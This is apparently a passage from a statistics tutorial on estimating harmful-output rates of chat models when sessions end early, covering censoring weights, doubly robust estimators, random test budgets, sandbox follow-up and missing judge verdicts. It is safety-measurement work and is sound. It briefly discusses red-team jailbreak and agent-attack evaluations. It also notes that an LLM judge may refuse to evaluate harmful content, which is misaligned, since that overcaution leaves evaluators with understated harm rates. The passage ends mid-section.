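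## Reweighting the sessions that remain

In the example where casual users leave, half of them leave after each turn. Those who stay face the same hazard as those who leave, so at the second turn an analyst can count each casual session twice, once for itself and once for a session whose user left. Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) generalises this by giving each session still running a weight of one over its probability of still being observed.

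The method comes from medical research. Robins and Finkelstein (2000) used it in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* to adjust for follow-up that ended early, drawing on health measurements that changed during the trial. *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti, 2001) traces the general theory to work by Robins and Rotnitzky in 1992 and by Robins in 1993.

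### Calculating the weights

The analyst first estimates the chance that the user leaves after each turn. The data have the same layout as for the hazard, but the outcome column now records whether the user left after that turn. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, fit one logistic regression per treatment group, using the rows from all visits. An operator comparing two AI models should likewise fit one regression per model, because users may leave the two models' sessions for different reasons. The predictors can include anything on record when the user decides whether to continue, but nothing recorded later.

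If p(k) is the predicted probability that a session leaves after turn k, its weight at turn t is

w(t) = 1 / [(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(t − 1))]

Every session has a weight of 1 at the first turn, since nobody has had a chance to leave. The weighted hazard is

h(t) = total weight of sessions with their first harmful output at turn t / total weight of sessions at risk at turn t

and the survival function is again the product of one minus the hazards.

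*Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several formulas that use the same weights and found weighted hazards the most reliable overall. One alternative adds up the weights of the subjects still under observation and divides by the original number of subjects. In simulated samples of 100 with heavy censoring, this gave a survival curve that rose at some point 9.2% of the time. A real survival curve can't rise, because a session that has produced a harmful output can't go back to having produced none.

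In the two-group example, persistent users never leave, so their weight stays at 1. Casual users have a 50% chance of staying after each turn, which gives them a weight of 2 at the second turn and 4 at the third.

| Turn | Persistent at risk × weight | Casual at risk × weight | Weighted total | Weighted harmful | Weighted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 × 1 | 800 × 1 | 1,000 | 14.0 | 1.40% |
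| 2 | 190 × 1 | 398 × 2 | 986 | 13.5 | 1.37% |
| 3 | 180.5 × 1 | 198 × 4 | 972.5 | 13.0 | 1.34% |

The estimated risk over three turns is

1 − 0.98600 × 0.98633 × 0.98665 = 4.0%

which is the true value. The unweighted hazard rose from 1.40% to 2.65%, but the weighted one falls slightly, as it should in a mix of users whose own hazards are constant.

The analyst needs weights only for the endings treated as censoring, which depend on the question. To estimate the risk if nobody left but the filter stayed on, the analyst weights for departures and keeps blocks as competing events. To estimate the risk without the filter, the analyst weights for blocks too.

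### When the log lacks the user's type

Suppose the same log does not record who is persistent. After the first turn, 588 of the 986 unharmed sessions continue, so the best available estimate of everyone's chance of staying is 59.6%, and every session at the second turn gets a weight of 1.68. After the second turn, 378.5 of 576.5 continue, so the weight at the third turn is 2.55. All sessions at a given turn have the same weight, so the weights cancel in the hazard formula. The hazards stay at 1.95% and 2.65%, and the estimated risk stays at 5.9%.

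*Ensemble Machine Learning and Statistical Procedures for Dynamic Predictions of Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) warns about a similar mistake in scoring predictions. Analysts often take censoring weights from a Kaplan–Meier curve with no covariates, which ignores the possibility that doctors withdraw patients whose condition is getting worse. The worked table of 1,000 sessions also has no covariates, since it records only when and how each session ended, so weights cannot improve its estimates.

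### Covariates in a chat log

A useful covariate predicts both leaving and harm. Account age and the topic of the opening request are available from the start. Other candidates change during the session, including the moderation score of the latest message, the number of refusals so far, and whether the user has just retried a refused request.

Most of these are cheap to obtain. Kireyev represented the content of each opening prompt as 1,024 numbers, added a moderation score, and paid about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations to have a language model label refusals. The labels contain errors, since two classifiers agreed on only 89% of the responses that both labelled. He also recommends including the date. Doing so changed the estimated effect of a refusal by at most 0.13 percentage points in his largest datasets, although the refusal rate tripled within a few months in one of them.

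Covariates that change during the session matter most because they record what the user has just experienced. In the refusal example, 30% of the 900 users who got an answer stayed, compared with 15% of the 100 who got a refusal. Account age and topic would not separate these users if the model refuses some requests and answers others on the same topic. If the analyst knows about the refusals, the 270 users who stay after an answer get a weight of 3.33 and the 15 who stay after a refusal get 6.67. When the hazard is 5% for everyone who got a refusal and 0.5% for the rest, the weighted hazard is

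(900 × 0.5% + 100 × 5%) / 1,000 = 0.95%

which is correct. Without weights it was 0.74%.

Separate Kaplan–Meier curves for each type of user also worked in the two-group example, but only because a user's type never changed. An analyst cannot sort sessions at the start by how many refusals they will later contain. Weighting avoids this problem because the analyst re-estimates the chance of leaving at every turn.

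Liver transplant waiting lists have the same difficulty. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* explains that blood measurements taken after a patient joins the list affect both survival and the chance of a transplant, so adjusting only for earlier measurements is not enough.

Later measurements matter more in some datasets than in others. Kawahara, Shinozaki and Matsuyama (2020), in *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring*, simulated a trial with 30% censoring in which a changing covariate affected both censoring and the event. Adjusting only for what was known at the start left an error of 0.5 percentage points in one group, compared with about 0.1 when the weights also used the changing covariate. But in a real heart disease trial with 7,832 patients, changes in cholesterol had almost no effect on dropout or on the event. The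 Kaplan–Meier estimate of five-year risk in one group was 2.34%, and the weighted estimate was 2.39%.

Weights can also make an estimate worse. In the other version of the refusal example, where the 15 who stay face a hazard of 20% and the 85 who leave would have faced 1%, the unweighted estimate of 1.53% was already above the true 0.84%. Weighting by refusals treats the 15 as typical of all 100, and the estimate rises to

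(900 × 0.5% + 100 × 20%) / 1,000 = 2.45%

The weights restore the correct share of sessions with a refusal, but the mix of users within that share is wrong. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a partial adjustment is better than none.

### Filters that always block

Weighting also requires positivity, the condition that every kind of session has some chance of still being observed at each turn studied. A filter with a fixed threshold breaks this condition. If it blocks every message with a moderation score above 0.9, the probability of continuing after such a message is zero, and the weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined.

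Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions cross the threshold after the first turn and the filter blocks all of them. Without the filter, their hazard at the second turn would have been 20%, compared with 1% for the other 900. If no other sessions end early, the log contains only those 900, each with a weight of 1, so the weighted hazard is 1%. The true hazard without a filter is 2.9%. Logging a million sessions would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

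This failure is easy to miss because a regression may predict a 2% chance of continuing for sessions above the threshold when the real chance is zero. That prediction implies a weight of 50, but the weight is never used because none of those sessions continue, and the weights that are used may all look moderate. Counting how many sessions in each score range continue past each turn is a better check than inspecting the weights.

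Xuan and colleagues simulated this kind of violation. In some of their scenarios, a patient's usable follow-up was certain to end once changing health measurements reached a set level. In these scenarios, all three versions of the weights they tried gave clearly biased results, even though the weight model included every relevant covariate. The bias was small compared with the random error in trials of 500 or 1,000 patients, but a chat log can contain enough sessions for the bias to exceed the random error.

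A turn limit is a milder case. If sessions stop at ten turns, nobody observes an eleventh, but weighted hazards need positivity only up to the turn of interest, so estimates for the first ten turns are unaffected. Chen and colleagues show that some other formulas are more sensitive to such a limit. One estimates survival by adding up the weights of subjects who have the event later, so it misses everyone whose event would come after the limit. In a simulation that stopped at time 6, true survival at time 5 was 31.7%, but this formula gave 9.2% even with 5,000 subjects.

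A probability close to zero also causes problems. Kireyev could not get a usable estimate for Llama 2 13B, which refused 68% of the risky prompts in his data. For nearly half of those prompts, the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%, so the log contained few answered prompts to compare them with. He notes that the models operators most want to study may be the hardest to study from logs. The same problem arises with a nearly strict filter, or with users who almost always leave once they have what they came for.

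### Large weights

When few sessions of a certain kind stay, each one carries a large weight and the estimate depends heavily on what happens in it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

This differs from Kaplan and Meier's quantity of the same name. If all weights are equal, the formula gives the actual number of sessions. At the third turn of the two-group example, 180.5 sessions have a weight of 1 and 198 have a weight of 4, so the formula gives 972.5² / 3,349 = 282. The 378.5 sessions are equivalent to about 282 equally weighted ones, a modest loss.

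If 90% of casual users leave after each turn instead of 50%, only about 8 casual sessions reach the third turn. Each has a weight of 100, and the effective sample size drops to 12. Usually none of the 8 becomes harmful, and the estimated hazard is 0.9%, compared with a true hazard of 1.3%. If one does, it counts as 100 harmful sessions and the estimate rises to about 11%.

Truncation limits this effect by capping the weights. The next table shows what different caps do to the third turn in the same example.

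| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate of the hazard | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.3% | 12 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 17 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 69 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 4.8% | 188 |

A lower cap on the weights makes the estimate steadier but moves it back towards the unweighted one. No cap is right for every log, so an operator should report results for several. *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) sets a floor of 0.02 on the probability of remaining under observation, which caps the weights at 50. Kireyev limits his predicted probabilities of refusal to between 0.02 and 0.98, and excludes a model from his main results if the effective sample size of its refused conversations is below 100.

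Even an effective sample size in the hundreds can be too small when harmful outputs are rare. At a hazard of 0.5%, for instance, 282 sessions would produce only one or two.

Another remedy is to stabilise the weights, for example by multiplying each one by the overall probability of staying until that turn. This factor is the same for every session at a given turn, so it cancels in the weighted hazard and doesn't change the survival curve. It does affect the result when a model combines several turns into one number.

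Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with 800 patients, of whom 320 have the event in the first month. Half of the other 480 are then censored at random, and 60 of the remaining 240 have the event in the second month. Ordinary weights of 2 restore the second month to 120 events among 480 patients, and the average monthly rate is 440/1,280 = 34.4%. Stabilised weights leave the second month at half that size, with 60 events among 240 patients, and the rate becomes 380/1,040 = 36.5%. An operator who used stabilised weights to calculate a single harmful-output rate per turn would likewise give late turns too little weight. In the paper's simulations, however, stabilising the weights by facts known at the start improved precision by as much as 20%.

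### How well the weights work

No published harmful-output rate from a live chat product appears to use these weights, so the evidence on their accuracy comes mostly from simulated patients. The weights work very well under good conditions. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, high-risk subjects tended to drop out early, so only 27% of events were observed. True survival at the last time point was 31.7%. With 5,000 subjects, Kaplan–Meier overstated it by 13.4 percentage points on average, while weighted hazards were off by only 0.03 points. With 100 subjects, weighted hazards still overstated survival by 2.2 points, and individual estimates varied widely. These simulations used the true probabilities of staying, which an operator would have to estimate.

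Farahmand and colleagues estimated the probabilities and tested the effect of getting their model wrong. They looked at net benefit, which measures how useful a risk prediction is for deciding whom to treat. When two covariates drove both censoring and the event, methods without weights understated net benefit by up to 58%. Including both covariates in the weight model reduced the error to at most 4%. When the weight model omitted one of them, the error reached 23%, and in the worst case a 90% confidence interval contained the true value only 42% of the time.

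The partial correction probably arose in part because the two covariates had a correlation of 0.5, so one could stand in for the other to some extent. *Correcting for Missing Data When Evaluating Surrogate Markers in a Clinical Trial* (2026), however, found less benefit in a related problem, where some patients' measurements were missing: a weight model with only one of the two variables it needed was about as biased as no correction. Including an unnecessary term in the model did no harm.

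The form of the censoring model matters as well as the choice of covariates. When Farahmand and colleagues made censoring depend nonlinearly on the covariates, weights from a linear model stayed biased. A model that allowed nonlinear relationships kept the error within 7% for most of the decision thresholds they tried, and it lost little precision when the true relationship was linear. They still advise caution with machine-learning methods, which need large samples, and recommend choosing covariates based on knowledge of why people leave.

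Analysts can check whether the weights restore the original mix of sessions. In the two-group example, casual users make up 52% of the sessions at the third turn before weighting and 81% after it, which is the share they would have if nobody had left. *Risk-set reconstruction balance* (2026) develops formal versions of this check and finds that they respond to any omitted term that affects censoring, whether or not it predicts the outcome. Omitting a term biases the estimate only if the term is also related to the outcome, so an imbalance may be harmless. It is a worse mistake to take balance as proof that the weights are right, because balance on recorded covariates doesn't show that unrecorded ones are balanced.

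### Doubly robust estimators

An alternative to weighting is to predict what would have happened in the sessions that left. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches and needs only one of them to be right. For a single turn, it averages the following quantity over all sessions, including those that left:

m + (r / e) × (y − m)

Here m is the predicted probability of a harmful output, e is the predicted probability that the session is still observed, r is 1 if it is observed and 0 if not, and y is 1 if the output was harmful and 0 otherwise. Every session contributes its prediction m, and sessions that are still observed also contribute their prediction error multiplied by their censoring weight.

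In the refusal example, the hazard is 5% after a refusal and 0.5% after an answer. If the analyst wrongly predicts 1% for every request but has the right probabilities of staying, the weighted errors average −0.5 percentage points for the 900 answered requests and +4 points for the 100 refused ones. Averaged over all 1,000 requests, these errors lower the estimate by 0.05 points, from 1% to the correct 0.95%. If the predicted hazards are right instead, the errors average zero, so wrong probabilities of staying do not bias the estimate.

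Kawahara and colleagues extended this to several time points. In their simulation with 30% censoring, true survival in one group was 81%. Weighting with the wrong model overstated it by 1.9 points, and prediction with the wrong event model by 2.0. The doubly robust estimate was within 0.3 points when either model was right, but off by 1.9 points when both were wrong.

Both models use the same recorded covariates, so a missing covariate can make both wrong. If the user's type is missing from the log in the two-group example, a doubly robust estimator gives 5.9%, as the other methods do. Kawahara and colleagues' version also requires predicting how the covariates would have developed. In a chat, this means predicting refusals and retries in turns that never took place, which is probably harder than predicting a patient's cholesterol.

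### Errors clustered by user

Xuan and colleagues point out that ordinary standard errors are invalid after weighting, and that common corrections do not account for uncertainty in the weights. They use the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random samples drawn with replacement from the data. Farahmand and colleagues draw 500 such samples and refit the censoring model in each.

For a chat log, the analyst should draw users instead of sessions and include all of a user's sessions whenever that user is drawn. In Kireyev's largest dataset, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, grouping conversations by address made the standard error 6.55 times as large. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the model's 29,936 conversations contained about as much information as 700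 independent ones. Without the grouping, Kireyev would have reported that refusals made this model's users significantly more likely to continue.

Repeat users also make the effective sample size misleading, because its formula treats sessions as independent. If one persistent user produces most of the sessions with large weights, the estimate depends largely on that user. This is impossible to check in logs without user identifiers, such as one of Kireyev's two sources. He grouped nearly identical prompts instead, which would miss a user who sends many different requests.

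## Random stopping and follow-up of stopped sessions

Censoring weights estimated from a log depend on a model of why users leave, and that model can be wrong. If the evaluator instead decides by random draw how long to watch each session, no such model is needed, because the evaluator sets the chance of watching and so knows the weights exactly.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 opening prompts, of which 200 look suspicious and 800 look ordinary, and can afford 400 runs of ten turns. The tester runs all the suspicious prompts and a random 200 of the ordinary ones, so each ordinary run has a weight of 4. If 30 suspicious runs and 2 ordinary runs turn harmful, the estimated rate for all 1,000 prompts is

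(30 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 1,000 = 3.8%

Without weights, the estimate would be 32/400 = 8%. Positivity holds by design because a random draw gives every prompt some chance of a full run. A fixed shorter limit for ordinary prompts would rule out this correction at later turns.

### Time-to-unsafe-sampling

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, apply random budgets to repeated sampling. They send the same prompt to a model many times and define the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. T therefore counts responses to one prompt, as in Topol's tests, not turns of a conversation.

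For a well-aligned model, T can be very large. If one response in a million is unsafe, a tester who samples ten responses per prompt will almost never see a failure. The tester therefore sets a budget, C, on the number of responses sampled per prompt, and observes only the smaller of T and C.

The aim is to forecast T for each new prompt instead of estimating one rate for all prompts. A lower predictive bound is a number L, calculated from the prompt alone, such that T is at least L with a chosen probability, for example 90%. If a prompt produces an unsafe response 0.1% of the time, independently at each try, the chance of 105 safe responses in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁵ = 90.0%, so the bound is 106. For a prompt ten times as risky, the bound is 11. An operator could use these bounds to limit how often users may regenerate an answer, or to decide which prompts need stricter checks.

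Real failure rates are unknown, so the method starts with a prediction model and then corrects it. The model, trained on separate prompts, estimates the number of responses by which a prompt has a given chance τ of having failed. Call this estimate q. If the model were accurate, setting τ to 10% would give a 90% bound. Calibration looks for the τ that works in practice. For each candidate, it estimates the miss rate, which is the share of prompts that fail before their bound:

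miss rate = (1/n) × the sum of w over prompts that fail before q and have a budget of at least q

w = 1 / P(budget is at least q)

Here n is the number of calibration prompts. The method then takes the largest τ such that the estimated miss rate is at most 10% at τ and at every smaller value.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, and a coin flip gives each one a budget of 60 responses or none. Of the 500 or so prompts with a budget, 40 fail before the 50th response and 55 before the 60th. If every prompt had a bound of 50, the estimated miss rate would be 40 × 2 / 1,000 = 8%. With a bound of 60 it would be 11%, so the right bound lies between 50 and 60. When all prompts share one bound, the miss rate is one minus the survival function just before that bound, so the same calculation gives an ordinary harmful-output rate.

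The formula leaves out some failures that the tester saw. A prompt that has a budget of 5 and fails at the third response has certainly missed a bound of 50. But a prompt that survives the same budget might fail at the sixth response or the sixtieth, so the tester can't tell whether it would miss the bound. Counting the first kind of prompt without knowing the outcome of the second would repeat the mistake behind the 15% rate in the worked table, which left out harmless sessions that ended early.

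### What the guarantee promises

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bound holds for a new prompt with probability at least

1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n )

where α is the target miss rate and γ is the largest possible weight. This is true for any language model and any budget, even if the prediction model is poor, although a poor model will usually give less useful bounds.

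With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and δ = 5%, the square-root term is 4.4 percentage points, so a 90% target gives a guarantee of 85.6%. A largest weight of 10 would reduce the guarantee to about 72%. Large weights are a problem for the same reason as in a chat log, but here the tester can avoid them by keeping the chance of a full run high enough.

New prompts must also come from the same source as the calibration prompts. If a new jailbreak spreads among users, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so an operator who selects the prompts with the highest bounds and relaxes the checks on them cannot assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

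### Spending the budget

A simple design draws every prompt's budget from the same distribution. Few budgets are then long enough to reach a high bound, and those few get very large weights. Davidov and colleagues instead skip some prompts and give the rest a full run, up to the length the model predicts or a fixed cap. A shorter run would often end before the bound, and a longer one would produce responses the calculation doesn't use.

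The tester runs each prompt with a probability proportional to one over the square root of the run's length, up to a maximum of one. This makes the average weight as small as the limit on total responses allows. Suppose half of the prompts need 100 responses, half need 400, and the limit is an average of 100 per prompt. If the tester divides the responses equally between the two kinds, every 100-response prompt is run but only a quarter of the 400-response prompts are, and the average weight is 2.5. Under the square-root rule, the tester runs two thirds of the 100-response prompts and one third of the 400-response prompts. The average weight falls to 2.25 and the largest weight falls from 4 to 3.

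The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences whose first halves serve as prompts for a model to complete. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier judged whether each was toxic. With a target of 90%:

- The prediction model alone gave bounds that were too low, so more than 90% of them held.
- Budgets drawn from one distribution gave invalid and erratic bounds when the average budget was small.
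- The optimised budgets kept the share of bounds that held close to 90%, with little variation between runs. The bounds rose as the budget grew, and ended up higher than those from the prediction model alone.

In a simulation with invented prompts, the prediction model erred in the other direction, and its bounds held less often than they should have. Calibration corrected both errors. It took about 43 minutes on six graphics processors at an average budget of 300 responses per prompt, which is quick for a model of this size.

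The test shows that the weights work when the evaluator controls the stopping. It involved one small model and no users, so it provides no evidence about whether the weights work when users leave sessions in a live product.

### Budgets that follow the conversation

The budget in this method may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. A tester may plan longer runs for prompts about weapons, but may not extend a run because the third response was almost unsafe. The weight uses only the chance of a long run given the prompt, so it would be wrong if the responses affected that chance.

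Suppose a tester starts 100 attack conversations from similar prompts. In 50 of them the first response is borderline, and 20 of these would turn harmful by the fifth turn. The other 50 would stay harmless, so the true rate is 20%. The tester continues all the borderline conversations and a random 10 of the others, 60 in all. If the weights are based on the prompt alone, each continued conversation gets a weight of 100/60 = 1.67, and the estimated rate is 20 × 1.67 / 100 = 33%.

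Letting the weight depend on the response as well fixes this. Borderline conversations had a 100% chance of continuing and get a weight of 1, and the others had a 20% chance and get a weight of 5. The estimate is then 20 × 1 / 100 = 20%, which is correct. At each turn the tester may base the chance of continuing on everything seen so far, as long as they record that chance and make a fresh random draw before seeing the next response. The weight then has the same form as a weight for departures, but its probabilities are known rather than estimated.

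Feldman and Romano develop budgets of this kind for jailbreak conversations in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), with a method called DAPRO. To decide which conversations to continue, the tester needs a forecast that changes as each conversation goes on. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) describe a model that predicts the probability of the event at every later turn from the conversation so far. They trained it on conversations of up to 200 turns between Qwen 2.5 14B and four target models of at most 14 billion parameters. If the forecast is poor, the tester will continue the wrong conversations and get a less precise estimate, but the weights will still be correct.

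### Continuing runs that users stopped

Random budgets work in a test because the tester controls the whole conversation, but in live use the user can stop at any time. Lotan and colleagues propose a way to combine random budgets with user stopping. For example, if an employee asks an AI agent to fix some software and gives up before it succeeds, the organisation continues a random share of such runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent cannot affect real systems. The organisation selects runs after the employee has stopped, so it knows each run's chance of selection whatever the employee's reason for stopping. Their proof allows stopping to depend on how long the task would have taken.

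Their method, PROBE, forecasts the number of steps an agent needs to complete a task. Because a long time is now the bad outcome, it gives an upper bound, U, and an error occurs when the task takes longer than U. Let C be the step at which observation ends, including any continuation in the sandbox. The weighted error for one task is

e = 1 / P(C ≥ U) if observation reaches U and the task is unfinished by then, and 0 otherwise

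On average, this equals the true probability of an error. But it is very uneven, since most tasks contribute zero and a few contribute a large number. PROBE therefore adds a correction that uses a model's guess, ρ, at the probability of an error:

corrected error = e + ρ × (1 − r / P(C ≥ U))

where r is 1 if observation reaches U and 0 if not. Suppose the organisation continues one run in five and the model guesses 10%.

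| Outcome | Corrected error |
|---|---|
| Run not continued | 0.10 |
| Run continued, task finished by U | −0.40 |
| Run continued, task unfinished at U | 4.60 |

If the true probability of an error is 20%, twice the guess, the average is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (0.8 × (−0.40) + 0.2 × 4.60) = 0.20

so the bad guess does no harm on average. Rearranged, this is the doubly robust formula for a single turn with a known probability of observation, so one of its two parts is always right. After each task, PROBE raises later bounds if the corrected error was above the target and lowers them if it was below.

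In the largest test, agents worked on real software problems. Each of ten repetitions had 1,000 tasks and an average budget of 15 steps per task. The table shows how often the bounds held and how high they were on average.

| Method | Held, target 90% | Average bound | Held, target 80% | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction model alone | 81.7% | 80 | 69.8% | 63 |
| Weighted errors | 84.2% | 85 | 72.4% | 65 |
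| Weighted errors, with a penalty for skipped tasks | 97.4% | 258 | 91.3% | 192 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 79.6% | 80 |

Weighted errors are right on average but did badly on their own. Each skipped task counted as zero and lowered the bounds slightly. A rare large error should have raised them again, but the program limited how far its settings could move, which cut off part of the correction. Adding a penalty for every skipped task overcorrected and more than doubled the bounds. PROBE came close to both targets, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from how it chooses runs.

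These results are better evidence for PROBE than its guarantee is, because the guarantee is loose for a stream of this length. One term in the guarantee accounts for random variation in the draws. If the smallest permitted chance of observation were 10%, that term would be about 25 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and would fall to about 2.4 points only after 100,000.

The experiments tested the method on task success, not harm. The software test only approximated success, because it took the length of each recorded run as the outcome whether or not the agent had solved the problem. Every experiment also assumed that the user had run nothing before the organisation took over, so none tested continuing sessions that users had stopped. Lotan and colleagues mention unsafe behaviour as another possible event. The algebra would still hold for it, since the weights depend only on how the organisation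 draws the runs.

### Following up 45 of 450 departures

In the worked table, 450 users left after the first turn. Suppose the operator picks 45 of these sessions at random and continues them in a sandbox for two more turns, with the filter off and simulated users writing the messages. Six produce a harmful output. Each of the 450 sessions had a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so each continued session represents ten sessions, which gives an estimate of 60 harmful sessions among the 450.

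If leaving were unrelated to risk, the 450 sessions would face the same hazards as those that continued, 2% at the second turn and 5% at the third. About 6.9% of them, or 31 sessions, would then turn harmful. The follow-up puts the figure at 13.3%, nearly twice as high. If the other sessions that stopped early resembled those that continued, the three-turn risk without departures or a filter would rise from 7.8% to

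(10 + 540 × 6.9% + 60) / 1,000 = 10.7%

where the 540 are the 500 sessions that went on to the second turn and the 40 that the filter blocked after the first.

Six harmful outputs are some evidence that risky users leave early, but too few to be confident of it. The exact 95% interval for 6 in 45 runs from 5.1% to 26.8%, which includes the expected 6.9%. Between 23 and 121 of the 450 sessions could therefore turn harmful. If the operator continued 180 sessions and got 24 harmful outputs, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be roughly 9% to 19%, which excludes 6.9%.

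The operator could also give some sessions a higher chance of being continued than others. Suppose 50 of the 450 departures followed a refusal. Continuing 25 of these and 20 of the other 400 gives weights of 2 and 20. This works well if most of the harm is in sessions with a refusal, but a single harmful output among the other 20 would add 20 to the estimate. The operator has to set the chances from the record and then draw at random. If a reviewer instead picks conversations that look interesting, the chances are unknown and the weights can't be calculated.

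Follow-up is most valuable where weights from the log fail. In the refusal example, 85 of 100 users left after a refusal, and the operator could not tell from the log whether their hazard would have been 5% or 1%. A large product would have many thousands of such departures, so the operator could continue a random 2,000 of them for one turn. About 100 would turn harmful if the hazard were 5% and about 20 if it were 1%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

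The 250 users who left at the second turn need a separate follow-up, because they had already seen two harmless responses and may differ from the 450 who left after one.

### Tracing patients and simulating users

Medical researchers have long used random follow-up for patients who stop coming to a clinic. They try to find a random sample of the missing patients, and weight each patient they find to represent several they didn't look for. Frangakis and Rubin (2001) call this double sampling. It would suit studies that lose many patients, such as one of Kaposi's sarcoma in Africa. But some patients cannot be found. If a clinic looks for 45 people and finds 30, it still has missing outcomes for the other 15.

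A sandbox can continue every session in the sample, so it has no equivalent of the missing 15. But tracing a patient establishes an existing fact, whether the patient is alive. When a user leaves a chat after one turn, no second turn exists. The sandbox has to create one, using a message written by someone or something other than the departed user.

The simulated user's behavior can affect the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the 450 users who left were casual users like those in the earlier two-group example, with a hazard of 0.5% per turn. Over two more turns, between 4 and 5 of their sessions would have produced a harmful output. If the simulated users behave like persistent ones, with a hazard of 5%, the follow-up will give an estimate of about 44. Continuing all 450 sessions instead of 45 would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

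An operator can test the simulated users on sessions where the real user stayed. Of the 500 sessions that continued past the first turn, 10 turned harmful at the second. The operator can cut these 500 sessions off after the first turn, let simulated users continue them, and compare the number that turn harmful at the second turn. If 20 do, the simulated users are probably too aggressive. If the numbers agree, the simulation is realistic for people who stayed, which is some reassurance but doesn't show how people who left would have behaved.

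An operator could avoid simulating users by inviting a random sample of departed users to continue their conversations, much as a clinic traces patients who stop attending. Probably few would accept, and those who did might be the ones who hadn't finished what they came to do. The invitation might also change what they ask.

The difficulty is smaller for agents than for chatbots. A coding agent stopped halfway through a task already has its instructions and may need nothing more from the user. But the sandbox still has to replace the things the agent interacts with, such as websites, files and colleagues who answer email. Lotan and colleagues define the time to success as if the agent and its surroundings kept behaving as they did before the stop, and a poor sandbox would violate that condition.

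### Scoring withheld outputs

Sessions blocked by a filter leave better evidence than sessions the user leaves, because the user has already written the next message and the operator doesn't need to simulate one. If the filter stopped the message before it reached the model, the operator can send it to the model in a sandbox and get a verdict on the response. If the filter stopped the response, the operator may have a record of it, which then only needs to be judged.

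Generating responses to blocked messages solves the problem of a filter that always blocks, but only for the turn at which the filter acts. In the earlier example, a filter blocked 100 of 1,000 sessions as they began their second turn. The hazard among the other 900 was 1%, and no weights could recover the true figure of 2.9%. If the operator generates responses to the 100 blocked messages, about 20 will be harmful. Adding the 9 from the unblocked sessions gives about 29 in 1,000, which matches the true figure. If there are too many blocked messages to judge, the operator can score a random sample and weight it to represent them all.

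When a filter screens responses, the operator should score the response it withheld and not a new one, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose certain messages get a harmful answer 10% of the time, and a perfect filter withholds exactly those answers. All of the withheld responses are harmful, but only 10% of new ones would be, so scoring new ones would make the filter look almost unnecessary. If the filter interrupts a response halfway, the model has to finish it from that point before the operator can score it. Repeating this several times shows how much the verdict depends on chance.

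A filter that screens messages does not create this problem, because it acts before the model responds. A newly sampled response can therefore stand in for the one the user would have received. Sampling several responses per message gives a more precise estimate of the hazard, and the number of samples needed to get the first harmful response is the time-to-unsafe-sampling for that message.

Scoring determines the outcome only for the turn at which the block occurred. In the example, about 20 of the 100 blocked sessions have a harmful response at that turn, so a survival analysis needs no later turns from them. The other 80 would have received a harmless response and could have continued to a third turn. Their users never saw that response, so estimating the risk at the third turn still requires a simulated user.

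## Missing, late and mistaken verdicts

Continuing a stopped session or scoring a withheld response helps only if the resulting verdict is correct. The calculations so far have assumed a correct and immediate verdict on every recorded response. There are usually too many responses for people to read, so most verdicts come from an LLM judge, a language model with instructions for telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

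### Unjudged sessions

A database that stores only confirmed harm makes a response without a verdict look the same as a safe one, even though it may be harmful. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) points out in *ADVERSA*, a study of automated attacks on three models, that a judge trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to evaluate it. Verdicts would then be missing mostly for harmful responses.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge gives no verdict on 10 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Counting the unjudged responses as safe gives a rate of 10/1,000 = 1.0%. Leaving them out gives 10/970 = 1.03%. The true rate is 2.0%, which a person could find by reading the 30 unjudged responses.

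A missing verdict in the middle of a session is harder to handle. If the second turn has no verdict and the third is harmless, the first harmful output may have occurred at the second turn. The simplest sound rule is to censor every such session after its first turn, whatever the third verdict was. Keeping the sessions with a harmful third turn and censoring only the others would overstate the risk.

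This rule wastes some information, because a harmful third turn shows that the event happened at the second turn or the third. Statisticians call this interval censoring. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* (Wang, Hubbard and colleagues, 2017) describes it for Alzheimer's disease, which begins sometime between one study visit and the next.

### Agent runs that break off

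*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that use tools such as file sharing, in runs that averaged 14.7 turns. It gives a run the outcome "Indeterminate" if a tool or the test environment fails before the agent's behaviour is clear. In the paper's example, an agent tries to share an approved report but the sharing service is down. If judges disagree about a completed run, a person decides the outcome, so "Indeterminate" does not mean that the judges were unsure.

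Their unsafe rate divides unsafe runs by all runs under attack, including Indeterminate ones, so a broken-off run counts as not unsafe. The table shows how two other ways of counting would change the rate, assuming that runs under attack broke off as often as runs in general.

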